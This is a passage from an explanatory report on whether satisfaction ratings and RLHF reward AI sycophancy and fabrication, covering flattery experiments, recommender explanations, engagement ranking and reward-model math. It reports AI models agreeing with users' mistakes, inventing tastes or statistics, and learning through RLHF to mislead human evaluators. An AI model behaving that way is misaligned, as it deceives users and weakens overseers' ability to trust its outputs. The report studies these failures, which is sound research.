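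All the predictions were invented, so a difference in accuracy can't explain this gap. People found good news about themselves more believable. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive AI predictions also seemed more personalised, reliable and useful than negative ones. The paper relates this to the Barnum effect, the usual name for what Forer found, and to a general bias towards the positive.

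The experiment is probably this research's closest test of a tailored fabrication, because the content was false, personal and either welcome or unwelcome. However, it had no accurate prediction for comparison, and participants had no practical way to check what they read. It is therefore evidence that users rate fabrications highly when they don't notice them, but it doesn't show how many they would notice.

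### When flattery lowers trust

Other experiments found that agreement made people trust a model less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants first gave their own answer, then consulted either ordinary ChatGPT or a version instructed to agree with them. They had to use the model for the first question but not for the other two. In the ordinary ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the model and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the group whose model was instructed to agree.

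Ordinary ChatGPT probably also gave more correct answers, so this comparison mixes agreement with accuracy. To separate the two, Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among users of the sycophantic version, trust fell significantly if they saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). This fits the idea that people trust a chatbot less when they know it has made errors. It isn't conclusive, because each half had only about 25 people and Carro did not test whether the two changes in trust differed.

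Some participants became suspicious without seeing any correct answers. Sixteen of them kept using the sycophantic model and following its answers throughout. Fifteen of these 16 said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with whatever they believed. A company that judged satisfaction only by usage would have counted all 16 as satisfied.

Carro's version exaggerated its agreement enough that it would be hard to miss. The participants also knew that their first answers were guesses, so constant agreement was a clue that something was wrong. The river reader has no such clue, because she made no guess about the pollution figure. Carro also excluded 70 participants, including some whose sycophantic model had given accurate answers despite its instructions. Removing those accurate answers made the comparison clearer, but it also made the model more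 consistently agreeable than a real one would be.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two chatbots shifted towards the participant's opinion and two kept giving both sides. In each pair, one was complimentary and the other neutral. The table shows how authentic participants rated each chatbot, from 1 to 7.

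| Tone | Gives both sides | Adopts the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

People found a chatbot that praised them and agreed with them fake, but they found one that agreed in a neutral tone more authentic than one that gave both sides. An analysis of how authenticity affected trust found the same pattern for trust. The effect was small and came from a single ten-minute session on one topic. It is still relevant here because a briefing item with an invented figure, like the neutral chatbot, pleases the reader without complimenting her.

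In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) studied how much validation people want. About 1,000 participants read replies to conflicts at work or in private life that were critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or "hyper-sycophantic". Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest in work scenarios and disputes about tasks. In personal relationship conflicts, participants found the hyper-sycophantic replies warmer than the sycophantic ones.

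This curve may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, and their live chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. If its replies were closer to Yu and Rau's affirmative level than to their effusive one, higher trust would be consistent with both studies. Carro tested something closer to the extreme. Naveed and Fain's results fit less well, since even their strongly sycophantic version was not trusted significantly less than the baseline. However, their participants were discussing opinions, with no correct answer to judge it against.

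### Which conditions turn users against welcome answers?

Flattery that people recognise can lower the rating of a fabrication even if nobody detects the false fact, as in the last row of the first table. Besides Sun and Wang's result, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer weak evidence of this. Endorsement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply also had a warm, human tone, although the confidence interval only just excluded no difference. Tone had no detectable effect on perceived quality or willingness to return. A company that removes gushing praise from its product may therefore make it seem more honest without making it more accurate, and the change would not affect the river briefing, which contains no praise.

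People can give a lower rating for an error only if they know about it. A reader who works for the river authority would probably spot the 40 per cent figure at once, but a subscriber in another town would not. People also have less reason to look for errors in content that fits their expectations. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants tried to discover a rule for number sequences. Those who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those who talked to an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the participant's own guess, as did a chatbot instructed to confirm that guess. If a personalised briefing works the same way, it could lower the catch rate as well as raise the premium.

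People have more reason to check an answer when a mistake would have serious consequences for them. The river reader might telephone the project before donating to it, but not before rating a news item. The experiments provide only indirect evidence on this. Cheng and colleagues found smaller gains for endorsement when people discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, and Yu and Rau found a sharper loss of trust in work scenarios. Both comparisons involve other differences, such as live conversation or the subject of the dispute, so neither isolates the effect of stakes. Higher stakes could also make a welcome answer more attractive. Someone waiting for a medical result, for example, has more reason both to check good news and to hope it is true.

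**Repeated use.** Almost all the ratings in these experiments come from a single short session. Over months, a user has more chances to catch an error, and catching one may change how she judges the rest of the content. Suppose the briefing contains one fabrication a week and a reader has a 5 per cent chance of catching each one. After a four-week pilot, 19 per cent of readers would have caught at least one, rising to 46 per cent after twelve weeks and 93 per cent after a year. In practice the share would rise more slowly, because some readers check often and others never do.

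The effect on ratings depends on how long a reader stays suspicious after discovering a fabrication. If each discovery lowers approval of the next ten items by 10 percentage points, the total penalty rises from 0.65 to 1.65, and the break-even catch rate falls from 26 to about 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent catch rate, fabrications would still raise ratings overall. If the suspicion lasted for 30 items, the break-even rate would fall below 5 per cent and fabrications would lower ratings instead, but a reader who gets one item a week would take more than half a year to rate that many.

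## What do recommender systems show about satisfaction and accuracy?

A recommender system picks items for each user from a large collection of films, products or social media posts. The companies that run these systems faced the gap between what users like and what serves them well long before language models could write a news briefing. Recommenders learn mainly from clicks and ratings because these are very easy to collect. It is much harder to observe whether users made good decisions. A shop can see immediately that a customer clicked on a camera, but it would have to wait months and then ask her whether the camera suited her.

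Experiments can shorten the wait, and those closest to the river briefing concern the explanations that recommenders attach to items, such as "this film stars your favourite actor". Like the briefing, these explanations are short texts that a system adapts to a user's stated priorities. A user can like an explanation that tells her very little about the item.

### Rating an item before and after learning about it

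In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) distinguish between explanations that satisfy users, those that persuade them to try or buy something, and effective ones, which help them make good decisions. Several earlier studies that seemed to measure effectiveness had measured something else. One counted how often users accepted the first item a system offered, which shows how fast people decide but not how well. A pilot that counts thumbs-up also doesn't show whether users make good decisions.

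Their own measure, which they took from earlier work by Bilgic and Mooney, has three steps. The user reads the explanation and rates how much she expects to like the item. She then tries the item or learns more about it. Finally, she rates it again. If the explanation informed her well, the second rating should be close to the first:

rating error = |first rating − second rating|

Both ratings run from 1 to 7, so the error lies between 0 and 6. The vertical bars mean the direction of the error doesn't matter. Suppose an explanation leads someone to rate one camera 3 points too high and another 3 points too low. The average rating error is 3, whereas the differences would average 0 without the bars.

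The researchers ran four experiments, each with three groups. The baseline group saw an explanation that described none of the item's features, such as a note that a film was on a list of popular films. The non-personalised group read about features not matched to the participant. The personalised group read about the features the participant had called most important. Everyone also rated how good the explanation was, which gives the satisfaction score. Participants could decline to rate an item. The researchers drew the items at random instead of using a recommender, so participants had to judge unsuitable items as well as suitable ones.

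| Experiment | Explanation | Satisfaction (1–7) | Rating error (0–6) | First ratings declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films 1 | Baseline | 2.38 | 1.38 | 8.8% |
| | Non-personalised | 2.50 | 1.14 | 7.2% |
| | Personalised | 3.09 | 1.40 | 3.1% |
| Films 2 | Non-personalised | 2.72 | 0.96 | 4.3% |
| | Personalised | 3.31 | 1.33 | 15.2% |
| Cameras | Baseline | 2.83 | 1.77 | 23.9% |
| | Non-personalised | 2.38 | 1.14 | 16.7% |
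| | Personalised | 3.27 | 1.88 | 1.6% |
| Films watched | Baseline | 2.55 | 1.09 | 28.9% |
| | Non-personalised | 3.51 | 1.78 | 7.0% |
| | Personalised | 3.21 | 1.69 | 11.4% |

### Cameras described by the user's own priorities

The camera experiment gave the clearest result. Forty-seven people each rated four cameras. The non-personalised explanation always gave the type, brand and price. The personalised one gave the three features the participant cared about most, such as price, brand and zoom. Participants then read Amazon reviews of the camera, as a substitute for using it, and rated it again.

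People who read about their own priorities were more satisfied than those who read the standard description (3.27 against 2.38), and they declined to rate only 1.6 per cent of the cameras, against 16.7 per cent. But their ratings were less accurate, with an error of 1.88 against 1.14. All three differences were statistically significant. A company that judged the explanations only by satisfaction and by how readily people formed an opinion would have chosen the one that informed them less well.

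The gap in error can't be explained by the exclusion of people who declined to rate a camera, although this could have made the non-personalised explanation look better than it was. If everyone who declined had given the middle rating of 4 and been wrong by the maximum of 3 points, the non-personalised error would have risen only to about 1.45.

The measure also penalises extreme first ratings, because a rating of 4 can be wrong by at most 3 points, while a 1 or a 7 can be wrong by 6. Participants who read about their own priorities spread their first ratings more widely, which may explain some of their extra error. That error would still matter to a buyer, who is more likely to act on a firm opinion than on a vague one.

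The personalised explanations led to more error in both directions, but about 70 per cent of the extra error came from people underrating the cameras. The published averages imply that ratings that were too low contributed 1.48 points to the personalised error and 0.96 to the non-personalised error, while ratings that were too high contributed 0.40 and 0.18. In every group, people on average liked the cameras more after reading the reviews than before. The river item differs because it misleads the reader in the direction she hopes for.

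People judged a camera less well from the features they cared about, although Tintarev and Masthoff had expected the opposite, especially for a product with measurable qualities. One possible reason is the way they chose the features for the standard description. They had first asked 11 university staff and members of a photography club which features mattered, and the top answers were type, brand and price. These may be more informative about a camera than the features an ordinary buyer would pick. If so, a description based on the user's priorities covered what she wanted to read about but gave her less of the information she needed to judge the camera.

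Participants also rated the explanations a second time, after seeing the Amazon reviews. The personalised explanations' score fell from 3.27 to 2.67, the lowest of the three groups, while the other two scores rose. This would fit with people valuing the personalised text less once they knew more. The researchers left these second scores out of their analysis because some participants had confused the explanations with the reviews. The confusion presumably affected all three groups, but the reversal is weak evidence at best.

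The reviews also weaken the main result. Of the 370 reviews for the 22 cameras, 326 were favourable, so the second ratings may reflect the reviewers' positivity as much as the quality of the cameras. This probably raised the error by a similar amount in all three groups, since their average first ratings were almost the same.

### Weaker results for films

The two film experiments that used reviews gave similar but less certain results. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) describes the first in detail. Forty-six people each rated ten films. They were significantly more satisfied with the personalised explanations, but the differences in rating error could have been due to chance. Participants' comments give some idea of why. One wrote that the list of main stars "attracts me a little to watch the movie". Another, in the non-personalised group,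 lost trust in the system because it did not mention that the film was directed by Stanley Kubrick, whom they had named as a favourite director.

The first experiment did not cleanly separate personalised from non-personalised explanations, because even the non-personalised ones mentioned whether the film belonged to a genre the participant liked. The film's cover also gave everyone extra information. The second experiment removed both flaws, but it had only 33 participants, who rated three films each. Personalised explanations again led to higher satisfaction and larger errors, though neither difference was significant. This time people declined to give a rating more often when the explanation was personalised, the reverse of the camera result. The baseline group was unusable because seven of its 12 members rushed through or dropped out, and the others declined to give a first rating more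 than half the time.

In the last experiment, 48 people watched the films, so the researchers used 15 short ones, 3 to 30 minutes long, many of them family animations such as *The Wrong Trousers*. People given the baseline explanation, which was only whether a film was among the top 50 short films on a popular website, had the smallest rating error and the lowest satisfaction. But more than a quarter of the first ratings in that group were missing, and many of the rest were in the middle of the scale, which limits how wrong they could be.

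Personalisation made little difference once people had watched the films. The error was 1.69 with personalised explanations and 1.78 with non-personalised ones, and personalised explanations left people slightly less satisfied. Many participants had said that actors mattered to them, but they didn't recognise the actors in these films, some of whom only voiced cartoon characters. Personalisation seems to please people only when the details mean something to them.

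So the experiment where people actually experienced the items supports a general gap between satisfaction and accuracy, but not the narrower finding that personalisation widens it. The evidence for that comes mainly from the camera results. All four experiments were small, with about 15 people in each group, and the participants were students and staff at one university. The explanations were one or two sentences built from a template. The statements came from product data and were meant to be true, though some genres in the first experiment were wrongly labelled. The researchers varied which facts people saw but never tested invented ones.

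### Ratings that follow the system's own predictions

Many recommenders show a prediction next to each item, such as four stars out of five or a 90 per cent match. The prediction can influence the user's rating, which is another problem for anyone who uses ratings to judge the system. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that users tended to rate towards the prediction they were shown, whether or not it was accurate. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) treated this effect as anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a number they have just seen.

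Suppose a user would give a film three stars if she saw no prediction, but seeing one moves her rating a third of the way toward it. If the system predicts five stars, she gives the film about 3.7. The company then measures an error of about 1.3 stars, when the true error was 2. If it trains the system on her rating, it treats part of the system's own guess as evidence about her taste.

In 2014, the dating site OkCupid tested how much its match scores influenced users by telling some pairs that they were a 90 per cent match when its algorithm had scored them at 30 per cent. Christian Rudder, one of the site's founders, reported on the company's blog that people sent more first messages when they saw the inflated score, and that these messages more often led to a conversation. If the company had used messages to check its algorithm, the false scores would have looked partly right.

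This effect is limited, since Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect systems that manipulated their predictions. Detection is easier with films, where people can compare a prediction with their own taste. A label such as "top story for you" could raise the river reader's rating of an item without giving her any reason to be suspicious.

### Engagement against what people say they want

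Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time a post will attract. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of ranking with what users said they wanted. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. People can linger on a post because it makes them angry, so they may engage with posts they don't approve of.

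In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Comparing the algorithm's picks with recent tweets takes into account users' own choices about whom to follow.

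Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary), but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. So the algorithm did what the company trained it to do, and for politics this meant showing people tweets they wanted less. That gap is small, though, and for tweets overall, engagement was a reasonable guide to what people said they wanted.

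Milli and colleagues tested ranking by stated preferences instead, re-sorting each person's roughly twenty tweets by their survey answers. The ten tweets each person rated highest were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may still choose content that suits their views when they choose deliberately.

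This matters for a pilot because thumbs-up and survey answers are closer to stated wishes than to engagement. A company might regard them as the more responsible signal, and they probably are when it comes to limiting anger, but using them would not necessarily promote content that challenges the user. The re-sorted feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other side that people were glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

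A company can sometimes improve the content in its feed without losing its users' goodwill. Northwestern University (2026) reports a newer experiment that tested an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one that showed fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from extremely active accounts. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced participants' exposure to toxic content, and they continued to enjoy the platform. A pilot that measured only enjoyment might not have detected the reduced exposure.

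The two experiments are evidence that user signals influence what a working product shows people, and that the choice of signal changes the result. Neither experiment was designed to measure whether the posts were true.

### Explanations that a language model writes

Newer recommenders use language models to write their explanations, and those models can fabricate. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the problem partly to missing information. A model is trained on general text that ends at some date, so it may lack information about a new product or a user's changing taste, and it can invent a reason instead.

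*On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) tried to count unsupported statements in the explanations that recommender systems write. It used Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports goods and mobile phones. A language model broke each review into single claims, such as "the material feels cheap". Six systems wrote explanations of why the reviewer would like or dislike the product, and another language model checked each statement against the claims in the review. Depending on the system and the product category, the review supported between 4 and 33 per cent of the statements on average. Yet the explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

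The low figures don't mean that the remaining statements were false. A statement that a jumper is warm counts as unsupported if the reviewer wrote only about its design, even if the jumper is warm. The systems were also old by the standards of late 2026, and the most recent used Llama 2, a model from 2023. The more lasting lesson is that the similarity score was high for text that sounded like a review of the right kind of product, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

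An explanation can also describe the product accurately but misstate why the system chose it. *FIRE* (2025) gives examples of fluent explanations that offer vague feelings or generic praise without reflecting the reasons behind the recommendation. Users have almost no way to notice this because they can't see how the recommender works.

Users tend to like what language models write. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) summarises a study in which 97 people trusted machine-written explanations more than template-based ones and were more satisfied with them. In another study, ChatGPT wrote generic and personalised explanations of film recommendations for 94 people. Participants liked both kinds, but personalisation made the explanations seem more effective when the recommendation was less relevant. If that holds more widely, personalised text may raise a product's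 ratings most where the underlying recommendation is weakest.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of invented content. Its recommender found films by following links in a database. For instance, it recommended *Dark Water* to a user who had watched *Interstellar* because both are dramas. A language model then wrote explanations from different amounts of information. In the baseline condition, it received the real chain of links. In other conditions, it received the user's viewing history but not the chain, or neither. When it had no information about the user, it invented a viewing history or a taste for some genre.

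The researchers showed 216 people eight explanations each. Participants rated each explanation on six questions, including how satisfied they were and how well it helped them understand the recommendation.

| Information the model received | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Reader is a layperson, aim is transparency, no history | 3.63 |
| Reader is a layperson, aim is transparency, real history | 3.57 |
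| Reader is a layperson, real history | 3.49 |
| Real history only | 3.49 |
| Real chain of links only (baseline) | 3.12 |

The explanations with invented tastes scored highest, and the only ones based on the system's real reasons scored lowest. But these baseline explanations were also much shorter, averaging one sentence and 28 words. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, so length may account for much of the gap. The first two rows make a better comparison because their instructions differed only in the user's history. People gave nearly the same ratings to explanations built on an invented history as to those built on a real one.

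Participants had little chance of noticing the invented claims, because they were judging recommendations meant for somebody else. A user who reads "because you love westerns" knows whether that is true of her. Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people might spot false statements more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. The study therefore probably understates how many errors people would catch in claims about themselves. It may be more realistic for claims about the world, since the reader in the river example knows as little about the pollution figure as these participants knew about a stranger's viewing history.

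Across all the explanations, participants gave their highest average score, 3.78, when asked whether the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. Many of those explanations contained invented reasons. Fourteen language models also rated the same explanations. They too ranked the baseline last, and they gave the explanations with invented tastes nearly the same score as people did, so replacing pilot users with automated judges would not have exposed the inventions.

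### From choosing items to writing them

A classic recommender can only recommend films that exist, and anyone who watches a bad one finds out what it is like. Their disappointment can show up in later ratings. Someone who reads the river item doesn't learn from it whether the figure is right, so their later ratings are unlikely to correct it. Results from recommenders may therefore understate the problem for products that write their own content.

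The catalogue also limits a recommender, because ratings can push it only towards the most appealing items that already exist. If no project has cut pollution by 40 per cent, the system has no such story to promote unless someone else has written a false one. A language model can write the false story itself. The survey of trustworthy recommendation describes a partial remedy for recommenders, which is to let the model answer only with codes for items in the catalogue. This stops it from recommending products that don't exist, but a model writing a news briefing has no complete list of true facts to choose from.

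The camera experiment applies most directly to how a briefing selects what to include. A tool that printed only true statements, chosen by the reader's priorities, could please her and still leave her with a less accurate picture than a standard report would. The experiment can't show that she would prefer a false statement to a true one, because participants never had that choice. The film explanations with invented tastes come closer to testing this, but they concerned a stranger's preferences, and the participants' ratings had no effect on what the model wrote next.

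## Does training on human preferences favour agreement over truth?

Unlike the people who rated the film explanations, raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) influence what the model writes next, through the reward model. Raters reward truth as well as agreement, and the two usually go together. When the user is wrong, the reward models researchers have tested favour the user's error on a large minority of questions. Training then tends to make the false answer more common on those questions and less common on the others.

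### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tried to find out what preference data teach. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice:

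P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability. The regression estimates all the weights together, so it can partly separate agreement from qualities that often accompany it.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement alone would raise a 50 per cent win rate to about 56 per cent at most.

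However, users' beliefs are often correct, so preferring answers that match them does not necessarily mean preferring false ones. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the percentage of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
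|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For correct factual claims, it was 14 to 15 points in the first two datasets and 4 points in the third. But people also favoured agreement on factual claims that experts dispute, by 9.8 points in HH-RLHF, 7.8 in Chatbot Arena and 1.1 in Community Alignment.

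Higher stakes had no consistent effect. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. The three groups judged different answers to different questions under different instructions, so it's hard to say why their results differed. A company can't assume that its own users' ratings will resemble those in any of these datasets.

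### Convincing wrong answers

These are averages over ordinary answers, most of which don't try to persuade anyone of a falsehood. For a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each request had three possible answers: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception.

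The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, scored a sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the correction with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

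The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The bare corrections were also at a disadvantage because they gave no reasons. Part of the 95 per cent therefore probably reflects a preference for fuller answers. That preference may still favour the false item in the river briefing, since the model can invent any amount of detail about a 40 per cent improvement but can accurately report only that the project has published no results yet.

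Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes false answers more convincing to people. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

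The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a trial had shown that evaluators usually ran only a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
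|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, but the answers were hardly more correct than before. Evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

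In an example closely resembling the river item, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with quotations full of economic figures, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The untrained model also made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense, so training seems mainly to have improved the quality of the fabrications rather than introduced them.

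There are serious doubts about the experiment, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether it was true. The model that wrote the answers saw only the beginning of each passage, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the critics ran this set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

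Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, and gave both the writer and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, the other reading set-up or the programming task, so the original study's most striking numbers remain untested. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on information was deliberate, since real evaluators often lack the full text.

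The flaw partly matches the conditions of a real pilot, since the river reader doesn't see the source either. But a good briefing tool does read its sources. The critics either restored the passage to both models or withheld it from both, so nobody knows what would have happened if the writer had the passage and the judge didn't, as is usually the case in a pilot.

### How training magnifies a preference

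A small preference among raters can have a large effect on a model, and Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. They start from an idealised version of RLHF. Engineers want high rewards, but they also want to keep the model close to the one they started with, because a model that pursues the score alone can end up writing badly. So training looks for the mix of answers that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

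The KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. When β is large, moving away from the starting model costs little and training pursues reward harder. For any given request, the solution is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is that answer's reward, and π_β(y) is its probability after training. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights answers the model could already give, and the weight grows exponentially with reward.

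Now let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as confirming a user's mistake, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is the share of answers with that behaviour. Writing E₀ for an average over the starting model's answers and E_β for one after training, the change in the share is

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g × e^(βr)] − E₀[g] × E₀[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Since Z is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance, Cov₀, is positive, meaning that answers with the behaviour tend to have above-average weights. An answer's truth affects the result only if it affects the reward.

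Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, with a flattering falsehood or with the truth. It gives the false answer 20 per cent of the time, and the reward for that answer is 0.5 higher. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater chooses one answer over another depends on the difference between their rewards. With a gap of 0.5, raters choose the false answer 62 per cent of the time (σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62).

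With two kinds of answer, the formula becomes a rule about odds:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × gap)

If the false answer starts with a 20 per cent share, its odds are 0.25. At β = 1, the multiplier is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the odds rise to 0.41 and the share to 29 per cent. At β = 4, the multiplier is e² ≈ 7.39 and the share rises to 65 per cent, so a modest preference among raters is enough to make the false answer the usual one.

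| Starting share of false answers | Reward gap in their favour | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 29% | 65% |
| 20% | −0.5 | 13% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.6% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

If raters prefer the accurate answer by the same margin, the same training nearly eliminates the false one. A model that almost always gives the right answer barely changes, as the last row shows. Shapira and colleagues describe the change as proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share. This product is close to zero when the model strongly favours one answer.

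An increase from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent could still matter to a company with a million readers, but the risk is larger on subjects where the model has no firm answer, such as the volunteer project on the river.

When the training pressure β is small, the average rewards of accurate and false answers are enough to predict which kind will become more common. When β is larger, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the result, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that 20 per cent of answers are false before training, and that accurate answers always have a reward of 1. Of the false answers, 99 per cent have a reward of 0, and 1 per cent are so persuasive that they get a reward of 3. At β = 1, the share of false answers falls to 10 per cent, because their average reward is much lower. At β = 3, it rises to 51 per cent, and almost all of these false answers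 are the persuasive kind. A company that saw false answers decline during light training could therefore be wrong to expect further training to reduce them more.

How often raters prefer the false answer doesn't determine whether training favours it either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that depends on the average log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, where P is the probability that raters prefer the answer that agrees. Suppose that 90 per cent of the false answers are plausible and beat the accurate ones 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are absurd and win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then prefer the false answer in 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the false answers have the lower average reward, and light training would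 reduce them slightly. It would remove the absurd ones but make the plausible ones more common.

These results assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a finite sample and make mistakes, and real training stops early or finds shortcuts. The formulas are best read as describing the direction in which preferences push a model, and the shares in the table would not be good forecasts for a particular product.

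### On which questions does the reward favour the user's mistake?

Whether training favours agreement or truth depends on the reward tilt, the amount by which a reward model scores agreement above correction when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues measured it by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each request, a language model wrote 128 replies, half under instructions to support the user's view and half to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored the replies.

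The reward models scored the correction higher on most requests, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent the agreeing replies had the higher average score. This proportion was similar for all three models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

The instructions to be supportive may have made the model's responses warmer or more confident as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for these differences or for length. The reward models were also small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, whereas companies often use larger private ones. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that the tilt towards agreement exists than of how common it would be in a current commercial system.

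The next experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. It used best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. The covariance rule for best-of-N is similar to the one for training:

change in share = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

U is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so even a tiny advantage can have a large effect if it is consistent. In the worked example, if every false answer scored slightly above every accurate one, the selected answer would be false unless all N were accurate. The share of selected answers that are false would be 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59 per cent for N = 4 and 97 per cent for N = 16. In practice the scores overlap, so this share rises more slowly.

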